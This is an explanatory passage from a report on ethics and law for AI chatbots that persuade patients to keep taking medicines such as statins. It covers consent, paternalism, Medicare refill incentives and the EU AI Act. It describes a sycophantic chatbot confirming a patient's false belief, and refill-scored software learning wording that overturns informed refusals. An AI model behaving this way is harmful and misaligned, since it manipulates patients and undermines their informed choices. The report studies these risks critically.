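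Sycophancy is the greater worry for the patient's understanding. Suppose a patient writes, "I've been so low lately. My last cholesterol test was fine, so I don't think I need the statin." The result may have been fine because of the statin, and a chatbot that agrees would leave the patient with a false belief. Another patient might write that the aching is probably just age and they ought to push on. If the chatbot agrees, the clinic gets its refill but may miss a side effect. An agreeable chatbot reinforces whatever the patient already thinks, whether or not that serves the clinic, and a clinic that counts only refills will notice the problem only in the first case.

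### Simulated empathy before surgery

Consent to an operation is a harder case than consent to a refill because the patient may be frightened and can't undo the decision later. In *Large language models for surgical informed consent*, Rudra, Balke and colleagues ask whether a language model should show empathy during the consent process. They argue that surgical consent requires trust as well as accurate information, and that surgeons build trust through empathy. A language model is attractive because it could retrieve information and respond to emotion in the same conversation, but its simulated empathy raises concerns about autonomy, trust and transparency.

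Some writers distinguish two kinds of empathy in language models. In *active empathy*, the model responds as though it had an emotional connection with the patient, which risks misleading the patient. In *passive empathy*, it recognises signs of distress, such as fear or uncertainty, and alerts the staff. These writers recommend that hospitals limit language models to passive empathy and leave the comforting to people.

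Suppose a patient preparing for a hernia operation types, "My brother never woke up from his anaesthetic." An actively empathic chatbot might reply, "That must be terrifying, but you're in good hands." A passively empathic one would tell the surgeon about the brother, and the surgeon would raise it before the patient signed anything. In a blog post about the paper, Rudra worries about false comfort and subtle manipulation of the decision. "You're in good hands" could be both, since it encourages the patient to go ahead without telling them anything about the anaesthetic. TU Braunschweig's *Opportunities and Limits of “Simulated Empathy”* adds that patients must always know when an automated system is involved.

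The recommendation works well in surgery because a surgeon has to meet the patient anyway, but it is harder to apply to a statin campaign. If a clinic writes to 10,000 people and 5% of the replies show distress, even a 20% response rate would produce 100 alerts. A clinic without the staff to answer them would know that those patients were distressed and do nothing about it. A sender could also abuse the ability to detect distress by using it to find out when a patient is easiest to sway.

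The distinction also leaves out replies that acknowledge a feeling without pretending to share it. Answering the remark about the brother with only statistics would be cold. A reply such as "Thank you for telling us. Your surgeon will talk to you about this before you decide" seems harmless, provided the surgeon does have that conversation.

*Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason to be less strict. Hospitals already delegate much of the consent process to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well, so it would be fairer to compare AI with a hurried junior doctor than with an ideal surgeon. But nobody yet knows which would do better. The 2026 surgical review found that the evidence on consent with language models comes mostly from simulations and document analyses, and that older interactive tools have the best evidence for improving comprehension.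 *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* warns that many patients may find AI-assisted consent impersonal, a problem that removing all warmth could make worse.

### Consent to being influenced

A patient who has all the facts about statins may still not have agreed to be influenced by software. Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, describes AI as a third party in the doctor-patient relationship. Agreeing to see a doctor doesn't obviously mean agreeing to receive messages from the AI.

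People consent to something as it was described to them. A patient who agreed to "appointment reminders" hasn't agreed to weekly coaching, even if both arrive by text.

| Method | What the patient might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General terms of service | A clause about "communications to support your care" | The description is too vague, and few people read it |
| One-off opt-in | "May we send messages encouraging you to keep taking your medicines?" | It has to cover years of messages that may change |
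| Choice of style | "Just the facts", "Help me think it through" or "Push me" | It may cover the tone but not the aim |
| Stating the aim each time | "We're writing because we hope you'll restart your statin" | The patient learns this only once the message has arrived |

General terms are the weakest of these. Bioethicists usually object when patients consent to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate, and a clause about "communications" gives patients even less idea of what they are agreeing to. Such a clause may be enough for message A, which contains nothing unexpected.

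An opt-in is much better if it describes the system honestly. For message D, the request would have to read roughly, "We try different wordings on our patients and keep the ones that lead to the most refills. May we include you?" Some patients would agree, perhaps because they want as much help as possible. The request should also name who chose the aim, because a patient might accept encouragement from their clinic but not from a drug manufacturer. *Augmenting research consent* warns that a drug company could design a language model to subtly pressure people into joining its trial.

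Letting patients choose the AI's communication style gives them the most control over their daily experience. A patient who picks "Push me" has agreed to firm arguments, but not to misleading ones. Agreeing to be influenced also doesn't make consent to treatment informed if the patient is missing a fact they need about the drug.

Stating the aim in each message is the easiest method and the only one that reaches patients who have forgotten what they signed. It may not make the message less persuasive, since labeling policy messages as AI-written barely changed their effect. But it tells patients what the message is trying to do, so they can object. The best arrangement is probably an honest opt-in, followed by a short statement of the aim in each message, with a choice of style for patients who want it.

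### The objection that nobody asks for this consent

Doctors routinely influence patients without asking, for example by frowning, leaning forward or mentioning their own parents. Asking wouldn't solve the problem, because the wording and tone of the request would also influence the patient, so the doctor would need consent for that too. If consent to every influence is impossible, it seems unfair to demand it of software.

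The objection is right about ordinary advice, since patients go to a doctor partly to hear what the doctor thinks. Beauchamp and Childress's list of the elements of informed consent, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, includes the recommendation of a plan. Some influence is therefore part of the consent process.

Convention implies consent to much of the rest. When a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient holds out an arm, the nurse doesn't need to ask for consent aloud. Critics of "presumed consent" accept this example but deny that silence means agreement where no such convention exists. Patients have long known about plain reminders, and most would expect a clinic to ask about a side effect they had reported, so messages A and B need little more than an easy way to stop them. But there is no convention that a clinic may test sentences on patients until it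 finds the ones they obey.

A clinic can decide when to seek separate consent to an influence by telling a sample of patients how it works and seeing whether they object. This is safer than seeking consent only when a reasonable patient would be surprised to learn how the influence works. That rule is workable, but if every clinic adopted message D, patients would stop being surprised and the need to ask would seem to disappear. People can expect something without accepting it, as they do with junk mail.

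Another drawback of asking first is that patients who never get round to opting in may be the same ones who never get round to ordering refills. A clinic could send everyone plain reminders, with a way to opt out, and keep persuasive conversations for people who have agreed to them. The WellSpan colonoscopy pilot contacted only people who had opted in, so asking first is at least practical.

### Consent over several years

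A monthly message about a statin adds up to 120 messages in ten years. One agreement at the start can't reasonably cover them all, because the patient's health, the evidence and the software will all change. *Shared decision making is key to good patient care*, from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, describes decision making as an ongoing process. *AI and Ethics*, a review of language models in surgery research, describes consent to the AI's involvement the same way.

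Patients may also change their minds. A competent adult who refuses treatment today has refused it, even if they agreed many times before. This applies to the patient who chose "Push me" in January and writes in March, "Please stop. I've decided against it." A defender of the chatbot might say that the January patient foresaw this moment and asked for help with it. That would be a good reason to send one reply asking whether the patient is sure. It would not be a good reason to keep pushing, because the March patient may have learned something since, such as what it is like to live with aching legs. (Whether anyone may override a refusal for the patient's own good is a matter for the next section.)

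Patients can withdraw consent to treatment without withdrawing consent to being influenced, and vice versa. Someone may want a statin without the messages, or may stop the statin and still welcome advice about diet. The usual reply of "STOP" doesn't show whether the patient is refusing the messages, the drug or both. A clinic that misreads it may keep supplying a drug the patient has rejected, or cancel a prescription the patient wanted. The system should send patients one plainly worded question asking which they mean, and pass the answer to a person.

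A missed refill may also mean that the patient has withdrawn their consent, so the clinic should ask whether they have before sending any encouragement. It should ask for consent to the treatment again when something relevant changes, for instance when the patient develops a side effect, receives a new diagnosis or switches drugs. It should also ask for consent to the messages again when it replaces a reminder service with a chatbot that tries to persuade patients.

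### Patients who are frightened, depressed, impaired or under age

Frightened patients are usually competent, but they may not take in what they read. Some would rather not see the figures at all. They can waive part of their right to information, ideally in a way that lets them change their minds, so a message could include the question, "Would you like the numbers now, later or not at all?" Doctors have a legal defence, *therapeutic privilege*, for withholding facts that they reasonably believe would harm a patient. It doesn't permit lying, and because it depends on a judgement about that patient, it can't justify leaving the side effects out of a message to thousands.

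A depressed patient who writes "there's no point" about a statin might mean that a benefit of 2 in 100 is too small to bother with, or that they don't care whether they live, in which case someone should phone them today. Muthukumar warns that simulated empathy can be dangerous when people confide vulnerable thoughts to AI alone, because language models may not respond properly to a crisis. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, the warm models did especially badly when users said they were sad. A clinic that sends warm messages invites replies like this patient's, so it needs a person who reads them and can act on them. It should also avoid wording that relies on guilt, which many depressed people already feel too easily.

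For patients with dementia or another cognitive impairment, the clinic has to consider each decision separately. Someone with mild impairment may understand the offer of a reminder at breakfast but not the choice between a statin and a lower dose. If they can't make the treatment decision, it passes to a proxy or to instructions they left earlier, and the persuasive part of the message should go to the proxy. The patient's own objection still counts for a lot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may lack the capacity to authorise an intervention and still be able to refuse one. Disclosure is also less reliable, because a patient who reads on Monday that the messages come from a program may believe by Thursday that a kind nurse is writing them. For such patients, the clinic needs to repeat the disclosure in every message and leave out any claim to have feelings.

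When the patient is a child, it may be unclear whose consent the clinic needs. In some places, the law lets children who meet certain criteria decide for themselves. Otherwise, a parent usually decides. Suppose a 15-year-old with asthma keeps skipping a daily inhaler. A parent's agreement to the inhaler doesn't settle whether a chatbot may message the teenager every evening in the voice of a friend. The clinic should ask both of them about the messages, and tell the teenager before the first conversation whether a parent can read it. If the teenager refuses the chatbot, the clinic can still offer a plain reminder and a conversation with the asthma nurse.

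## Paternalism and the interests behind the message

A clinic that keeps writing to a patient who has stopped taking a statin will usually say it is doing this for the patient's own good. Overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good is *paternalism*. It is *soft* if the choice wasn't fully informed or voluntary, and *hard* if it was. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows the danger and still wants to cross, pulling him back is hard paternalism, and Mill thought the passer-by should only warn him.

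Both terms describe the person's choice, not the force that someone uses against it. A kind message can therefore be hard paternalism. (Some writers call any gentle influence "soft", which hides this possibility.)

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges as making people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well for a smoker who has asked for help to quit. When a patient has stopped taking a statin, the clinic first has to find out what the patient judges best.

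The timing of the judgement matters too. Suppose message C makes a patient feel guilty enough to restart, and a year later they say they're glad. They might have been equally glad to have stopped, since people tend to come to accept whatever they ended up doing. A fairer standard is what the patient would have wanted before the message arrived, if they had known the facts.

### One campaign, three patients

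Maria, Tom and Helen are all 70 and have never had a heart attack. Each took a statin from January through April, and none has ordered a refill since. Maria forgot when a family illness upset her routine. Tom's last blood test showed normal cholesterol, so he thinks the tablets no longer do anything. Helen's legs ached, and after reading reliable figures on her own risk, she decided that walking comfortably mattered more. She hasn't told the clinic.

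At the end of June, the clinic sends all three message C, the warm but incomplete one.

Maria wants to take the statin, so the message supports a choice she has already made, though a plain reminder would probably have worked as well.

In Tom's case, the message is soft paternalism, because his decision rests on a mistake and the message steers him away from the decision without correcting the mistake. Mill's passer-by may grab the man only because there is no time to speak, but the clinic has time to tell Tom that his cholesterol is probably normal because of the tablets. Telling him wouldn't be paternalism, and the effect might last longer, since if Tom restarts out of guilt, he could stop again after the next good blood test.

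For Helen, the same message is hard paternalism because it pushes her to change an informed and voluntary choice. She can ignore it, so one message does her little wrong, but a series would be worse.

The clinic could separate these patients by asking two questions. It could identify Maria by asking "Did you mean to stop?" and could usually tell Tom from Helen by asking "What made you decide?" Tom and Helen can still be hard to tell apart, because nearly everyone is wrong about something, and a sender who wants refills can always find a gap in a patient's knowledge. A mistake should count only if correcting it would change the patient's decision. The clinic can correct the mistake and ask again, and if Helen still says no, she has made her decision.

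Some hard paternalism is widely accepted. Many countries fine drivers who don't wear a seat belt, including drivers who understand the risk. But a seat belt is barely an inconvenience, and wearing one is the right choice for nearly everyone. In the invented figures used earlier, a statin prevents a heart attack or stroke in 2 people in 100 over ten years, and Helen would have sore legs from taking it. The clinic knows more than she does about statins, but not about how much she minds the pain. It should accept her refusal and tell her how to get in touch if she changes her mind.

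### Four models of the doctor-patient relationship

Helen might still want her doctor's opinion, and doctors disagree about how strongly to press theirs. In 1992, Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship. Zohny and colleagues used these models for their experiment with GPT-4. The remarks to Helen are invented.

| Model | What the doctor does | What the doctor might say to Helen |
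|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Decides what is best for the patient, even against the patient's preferences | "You need to be on a statin. I'll restart it today." |
| Informative | Gives the facts and leaves the choice to the patient | "It would lower your risk from 8 in 100 to 6 in 100." |
| Interpretive | Also helps the patient work out what they value | "What would sore legs stop you from doing?" |
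| Deliberative | Also argues for some values over others, as a friend or teacher might | "I think you're giving too little weight to your eighties." |

The paternalistic and deliberative doctors both want Helen to change her mind, but only the deliberative one has to convince her. In practice the difference can be small. Zohny and colleagues point out that patients may struggle to answer a doctor who argues for a treatment, even if the final decision is theirs, and that some may avoid care altogether if they expect an argument.

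GPT-4's four doctors differed in more than tone. In the published extracts, the paternalistic doctor presses for a mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast, "to prevent any possibility of recurrence", although no operation can rule out recurrence. The deliberative doctor settles on radiation and a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and a margin of tissue around it. GPT-4 also wrote the patients' lines, so some of this difference may come from patients who wanted different things. Still, a patient who chose the paternalistic style because she likes a decisive manner might end up with a different operation.

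#### Whether choosing paternalism removes the objection to it

Zohny and colleagues argue that patients have an autonomy-based reason to want a choice of style. If a patient chooses the paternalistic style, part of the objection to it disappears, because what people mostly resent about paternalism is that somebody replaces their judgement without asking. If Helen is tired of weighing risks and says, "Just tell me what to do", a firm instruction is what she asked for.

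But she has then let someone else decide what is good for her, and with software it may be unclear who that is. Zohny and colleagues recall a criticism of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life and left out quality of life. The critics called this "machine paternalism". A chatbot that counted only heart attacks and strokes, and not sore legs, would always tell Helen to restart her statin. Her choice of style removes the objection only if she knows what the system counts as good for her and would accept that standard.

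Patients may also choose the style that serves them worst. Tom is confident that he understands his blood test, so he would probably pick the informative style. A doctor who kept to the facts might still notice his mistake, but software that only answered his questions might not. Zohny and colleagues worry about an echo chamber, in which each patient picks the style that confirms their habits, and a patient who always defers to experts never learns to decide. Today, patients meet a mixture of styles because they can't choose how their doctors talk to them, but Zohny and colleagues don't think anyone should have to depend on chance for that. They built one chatbot that explains the drawbacks of each style and another that plays devil's advocate. A clinic could also require every style to correct any mistake that might change the decision.

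### When the sender has other interests

The discussion so far assumes that the clinic wants only what is good for its patients, and much of the argument about paternalism depends on that assumption. An insurer that presses Helen because it will earn a bonus can't claim, as a doctor who pressed her too hard could, that it acted for her sake.

| Sender | How it gains from refills | What it might prefer Helen not to choose |
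|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Better quality ratings, and perhaps fewer hospital bills | Stopping, or a drug that doesn't count towards its rating |
| Pharmacy | Payment for each prescription, and better scores with insurers | Stopping, or using another pharmacy |
| Drug company | Sales of its own product | Stopping, or a competitor's drug |

A financial interest doesn't make a message wrong. Maria gets the same help from a reminder whoever profits from it. The interest matters because it affects which patients the sender keeps pressing and which options its messages leave out. A drug company might happily send message B with its sympathy intact and only the words "a different medicine" missing. (The next section covers the legal limits on messages that drug companies pay for.)

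Insurers' interests also vary with the drug. Statins are cheap, so an insurer can gain a lot from each extra patient who takes one. With a very expensive drug, the insurer might save money if patients stopped taking it, and might then send less frequent and less warm messages.

### How Medicare rewards refills

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, pays insurers partly according to their members' prescription refills. Private insurers run its Medicare Advantage plans, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives each plan one to five stars, based partly on those refills. A plan with at least four stars overall can earn a 5% bonus. About 37% of plans with drug coverage reached four stars in the ratings used for the 2028 bonuses, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026). Pifer Parduhn (2026),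 in *Centene sues the CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings*, reports that insurers are suing to have their scores recalculated, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

CMS rates these plans on up to 43 measures, three of which concern adherence to medicines for diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol. CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* gives each of these three a weight of 3, compared with 1 for a measure such as breast cancer screening. For a plan scored on all 43 measures, the adherence measures make up 9 of the total weight of 81, or about 11%.

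The weight of the adherence measures is due to fall and then rise again. CMS will start adjusting the adherence scores for members' age, sex, low income and disability, and it gives a changed measure a weight of 1 in its first year. The Pharmacy Quality Alliance (PQA), which maintains the measures, sets out this timetable in *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023). RISE Health, a trade body, was still expecting the change in 2026.

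| Star Ratings | Year of the refills | Weight of each adherence measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2025 | 3 |
| 2028 | 2026 | 1 |
| 2029 | 2027 | 3 |

A refill in January 2027 will therefore count three times as much as one in December 2026, although it will not benefit the patient's heart any more.

Adherence may also count for more in later ratings. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul, sending billions of dollars more*, reports that CMS is dropping almost a dozen other measures and returning to an older bonus system, which will bring insurers more than $18 billion extra over a decade. Pharmacy Quality Solutions' *Half the Score*, a vendor's white paper, tells pharmacies that they can influence about half of a plan's rating. A vendor has reason to define that influence generously, and RISE Health cites a breakdown that puts pharmacy measures at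 20%. Whatever the share, pharmacists are under pressure too, because insurers also use adherence scores to evaluate pharmacies.

#### How the statin measure treats a decision to stop

CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2025) define the statin adherence measure. It includes members who fill a statin prescription at least twice in a calendar year, if at least 91 days remain from the first fill to the end of the year. CMS counts members as adherent if their fills cover at least 80% of the days in that period. For the 2026 ratings, a Medicare Advantage plan with drug coverage needed 90% of these members to be adherent for four stars on the measure and 93% for five. Members who fell short counted against the plan whatever their reasons.

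CMS excludes members who are in hospice care or have end-stage kidney disease from the refill measure, but not those who stop taking their medication because of side effects, even if their doctor agrees. A separate measure of whether people with heart disease get a suitable statin does exclude anyone with muscle pain. PQA (2026) reports that CMS is removing that measure from the ratings, while the refill measure stays.

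Helen's tablets covered the 120 days from January to April. If she belongs to one of these plans, she needs 292 covered days, or 80% of the year, to count as adherent, so she can miss at most 73. By the end of June, she has missed 61. She can still count as adherent if she starts taking the tablets again by 13 July and never misses a refill. If she starts later, she can't improve the plan's score on this measure until the next year.

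Restarting on 14 July would help her heart about as much as restarting on 13 July, but an insurer that cared only about this measure would press her hard for two weeks and then ignore her. The count starts again in January and includes her only if she fills the prescription twice. The insurer would then prefer that she either take the drug faithfully or never restart, and it would have little reason to encourage her to cautiously try another statin that she might give up in spring.

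CMS also recalculates the thresholds each year from plans' performance. If every insurer adopted messages that raised refills by two points, the thresholds would probably rise too. Patients would face more pressure, and few insurers would gain stars.

### Tuning messages on the doses patients take

Software can learn which wording works, so an insurer or clinic doesn't have to know this itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions, receives a score after each one and increasingly chooses actions that it predicts will score well. Message D works this way, using prescription refills as the score.

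Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) report a trial of the REINFORCE method in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*. They recruited 60 people with type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar at a Boston hospital. Everyone got electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their tablets. For six months, 29 of them also received daily texts that a Microsoft program selected, while the other 31 received only an introductory text and occasional reminders to connect their bottles.

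Each day, the program received the share of the previous day's doses that each patient had taken. It combined this with facts such as the patient's age, education and earlier messages to predict which features of a text message would work best that day. A text could stress the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of missing it, report the patient's recent record, mention loved ones, give information instead of a reminder, or ask a question to reflect on. The program then picked a text with the chosen features at random from a set of 128 that people had written in advance.

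Patients who got the texts took an average of 74.3% of their doses, compared with 67.7% in the other group. Adjusting for differences between the groups widened the gap to 13.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the adjusted gap is about twice the raw one and the interval is wide. The trial also had no group that received ordinary daily texts, so some or all of the benefit could have come from hearing from the hospital every day rather than from the learning.

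At first, the program often chose texts about the harm of missing doses, but over time it moved towards positive ones. This is reassuring, because a program scored on doses doesn't have to rely on fear. It also sent texts about loved ones to more patients as the trial went on. Such a text might touch a patient or make them feel guilty, and the score doesn't show which.

REINFORCE had safeguards that message D lacks. Patients gave written consent, their own specialists had agreed that they could be included, and the program couldn't write anything new. Even so, the score would be wrong on some days. For example, a patient taking a diabetes drug that can push blood sugar too low might be ill one day, be unable to eat and sensibly skip the dose. The program would receive a 0 and treat that day's message as a failure.

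The same problem affects refills. Suppose a clinic tests two messages on 1,000 people who have stopped taking a statin. The first explains what a normal blood test means, and the second says, "Your family is counting on you." These invented results show how many people order a refill.

| Patients | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 400 who forgot, like Maria | 120 | 120 |
| 400 who are mistaken, like Tom | 100 | 70 |
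| 200 who have decided, like Helen | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 220 | 240 |

The software will choose the second wording because 240 is more than 220. That wording corrects no one's mistake, brings back fewer people like Tom, and reverses 50 informed decisions. This can happen without anyone at the clinic intending it, and the total doesn't show it.

The clinic could count an informed decision to stop as a success, as a good counsellor would. But if stopping scored the same as a refill, the software might learn to talk people out of their tablets, because that could be easier. It would be safer to remove patients from the scoring once a doctor or pharmacist has recorded their decision, whatever it was. Changing Helen's mind would then not improve the software's score. Someone would still have to ask Helen what she had decided, which costs more than sending another text.

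### The public health case for persuasion

Clinics still have good reason to contact patients. Statins prevent heart attacks and deaths, and many people who stop taking them, like Maria and Tom, would want to continue if someone reminded them or explained the treatment. The estimate that non-adherence causes 200,000 deaths a year in Europe is uncertain, but even a small fraction of that would be many deaths.

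Small effects also add up. In the American trial of late refills, messages raised the share of days covered by 2.3 percentage points. Among 100,000 people, that equals about 2,300 more taking the drug all year. With the invented figures used earlier, if the gain lasted ten years, it would prevent about 46 heart attacks or strokes and give about 46 more people muscle pain, which many would accept in exchange. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the *prevention paradox*, because a measure that does a lot for a population may offer little to each person in it. A health official has good reason to care about the 46 people who benefit, but Helen can reasonably think she probably won't be one of them.

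A clinic that sends nothing also affects what patients do, because it leaves earlier influences unchallenged. Tom will go on believing that he doesn't need the drug, and if a neighbour has told him that statins are poison, no one will have answered that claim. This is a strong argument for telling Tom the truth, but a much weaker one for making him feel guilty, since the clinic can tell him the truth without doing so.

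The patients whom health services treat worst may have the most to gain. Zohny and colleagues note that language models can work in many languages, and that a voice version can help people who read or see poorly. The models could also help patients who feel rushed or intimidated in a consultation. The Chinese vaccine chatbot seems to have helped rural parents. Doctors sometimes explain less because they assume a patient won't understand. If a clinic gave up persuasive messages because well-informed patients found them annoying, these other patients might lose the only explanation they would get.

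They are also the easiest to pressure. Someone who has no regular doctor can't easily check what the chatbot tells them, and may worry that refusing will cost them the little care they have. Zohny and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 was 87% more likely to change people's minds than a human debater when both had personal information about them. The vaccine trials suggest that this advantage doesn't always carry over to health, but it would be unwise to assume that it won't. The argument from poor service therefore best justifies explaining things patiently in the person's own language, with a way to reach a human being. It does little to justify message C, which explains nothing.

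### Warmth as the cheap option

Some patients stop taking a drug because it costs too much, is out of stock or makes their legs ache. To help them, a health service has to lower the price, keep the drug in stock or pay someone to find a treatment that hurts less. A warm text message costs almost nothing, so a manager with a target for refills will be tempted to try that first and perhaps do nothing else.

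Defenders can reply that cheap messages don't prevent anyone from doing more, and might free up money for it. The Medicare measure also gives an insurer the same credit for a refill whether it came from a warm message or from making statins free. If empathic wording has as little effect as the trials suggest, an insurer that needs a higher score will have to try something else.

This reply is right about insurers that check whether the messages work. But an insurer just below a threshold may need only a few more refills. If 89% of its members are adherent and it needs 90%, it can look for the 1 in 100 members who are easiest to bring back. Those are probably people like Maria, along with some who find it hard to say no. The insurer can reach its target without helping anyone who can't afford the drug or bear the side effects.

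The planned adjustment for low income has a similar drawback. It is fair to insurers with many poor members, who may fill fewer prescriptions for reasons the insurer doesn't control. But the published score will no longer show the full gap between richer and poorer members. PQA recommended breaking the results down by the same characteristics so that insurers could see such gaps, which would help if they acted on them.

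Warm wording can also misdescribe the problem. "I know how hard it is to keep up with tablets every day" is kind to say to Maria, but it suggests to someone who has been choosing between tablets and groceries that the problem is their willpower. A sympathetic message about the cost would be more accurate, but if it came without a cheaper drug, the patient might reasonably find it more insulting than a plain reminder.

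A clinic can check whether its messages are replacing help by tracking what happens after patients report a problem. Suppose 300 people reply that they can't afford their statin, and another 200 report side effects. The clinic should know how many of the 300 got a cheaper prescription and how many of the 200 spoke to someone who could change their treatment. If all 500 got a sympathetic answer and only ten got anything else, the clinic should fund a pharmacist before it spends more on messages.

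## Laws and professional rules on persuading patients

The European Union has a law against manipulation by AI. The United States has no federal equivalent, so American clinics have to follow state laws on AI and older federal rules on health data, advertising, phone calls and medical devices. Few of these rules mention sympathy, but they determine much of what a clinic may send to the statin patient.

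### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, it postponed duties for high-risk systems and added new prohibitions.

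The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the fullest explanation of the ban but are not binding. A system breaks the ban only if it meets every condition below and each condition leads to the next.

| Condition | What it means | Does message C meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive methods | Probably, because nobody was worried |
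| Impaired decision | The person is appreciably less able to make an informed decision | Arguably, because it leaves out the pain and the other options |
| Changed behaviour | The person decides something they otherwise would not have | Sometimes, though the trials suggest rarely |
| Significant harm | The decision causes serious harm or is reasonably likely to | Usually not |

The first condition is broad. The Commission counts false or misleading information as deceptive if it is meant to deceive people and undermine their choices, or if it has that effect. It also lists misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. Message C does something similar, since it mentions the chore of daily tablets but not the aching muscles.

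Manipulation can violate the EU AI Act even if nobody intended it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or through reinforcement learning. This avoids the difficulty that some philosophers have with message D, where no person chose the wording. The Commission excuses incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions, but a clinic that let software choose its messages and never read them would struggle to use that excuse. Nor could the clinic rely on the Act's research exemption, which doesn't cover systems already in use on real patients.

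On the second condition, the Commission expects a person making an informed decision to know the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. This goes beyond ordinary consent to treatment and comes close to requiring consent to being influenced. The Commission also cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A promise of "a quarter less risk" that omits the starting risk could fail the condition for this reason.

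Regulators normally ask how the average member of the targeted group would react. If a system tailors its messages closely, they may instead consider how a particular person would react. This partly addresses the problem of messages that an average reader could ignore but one patient may find very hard to resist.

Most adherence messages would fall outside the ban because they don't meet its last condition, significant harm. The Commission judges significance by how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort don't count. Aching legs that recover when the patient stops the statin would probably count as temporary discomfort, while serious muscle damage would be significant harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water.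 If the company could have expected some users to suffer heart attacks and took no precautions, the ban applies even if it meant well. A clinic that had the muscle pain on record and still pressed the patient to restart would be in a somewhat similar position. But serious muscle damage from statins is rare, so a regulator might not consider it "reasonably likely".

In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary stress of quitting. Subliminal influence is manipulation on nearly any philosophical account, and here it may change an informed choice to keep smoking. Because of its harm condition, the ban allows some of what the previous section calls hard paternalism.

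The Commission's reasoning is easier to accept for smoking than for Helen's case. Quitting is good for nearly every smoker's health, while Helen weighed her own risk and chose to walk comfortably. But pressing her to reverse that decision would probably be legal too, because neither sore legs nor a changed mind is clearly a significant harm.

A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require that the system impair an informed decision, but the requirement about significant harm still applies. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with mental disabilities into buying expensive medical products. Loneliness alone isn't one of the protected situations, so a system that wrote lonelier-sounding messages to a patient who lives alone could be banned only under Article 5(1)(a),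 unless it also exploited something like the patient's age.

### The exception for medical treatment

A clinic might reply that persuading patients is part of treating them. Under Recital 29, an explanatory passage in the Act, the ban leaves alone lawful medical practices such as physical rehabilitation and psychological care for mental illness. Those practices must follow the law and medical standards, which can include getting explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative.

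It is debatable whether a refill message counts as medical treatment. The argument that it does is stronger when the patient's own clinic sends the message than when an insurer does. But the recital's examples are treatments that patients know they are receiving, while a text message can arrive without warning. Recitals also only help interpret the law and can't create exemptions of their own.

Even if message C counted as treatment, it would have to meet medical standards, and a clinic that hides a reported side effect to get a refill doesn't meet them. The exception therefore mainly helps messages such as B, which hardly need it.

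The ban also does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, a persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should be open about its aims, give accurate information and help people judge it for themselves. Message B would fit this description well if it added "We're writing because we hope you'll find a treatment you can live with."

The Commission does not consider a language-learning app manipulative for using subliminal techniques if users understand this and freely choose it. By the same reasoning, firm persuasion is much easier to defend when a patient has consented to it by picking "Push me".

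Other European laws cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading consumers or treating them aggressively, even if no significant harm results. A private clinic or an online pharmacy could therefore break the directive by sending message C, even if the patient's health never suffered. A public hospital that provides free care might not count as a business. Drug companies face a stricter rule, since EU law forbids advertising prescription medicines to the public, except in approved vaccination campaigns. A company that sent European patients a warm message promoting its own statin would probably break that rule whatever the wording.

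### When European patients must learn that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is responsible for this, and a clinic can be the provider if it had the system built and runs it under its own name. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

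The disclosure duty in Article 50 covers only a real two-way exchange in which the AI communicates directly with the person. If a patient answers "YES" to message C and a simple program orders the refill, this is probably just an automated response, and the clinic needn't mention AI. If a language model processes the answer and continues the conversation, the clinic must disclose the AI. When Dr Lee approves an AI draft and sends it under her own name, she doesn't have to tell the patient, because the AI communicates through her.

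Two other parts of Article 50 offer patients limited help. Companies must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied to older systems too, but a patient reading a text message can't see the mark. Organisations must also visibly label some AI-written text on matters such as public health, but only if they publish it to inform the public, which excludes a private message to one patient.

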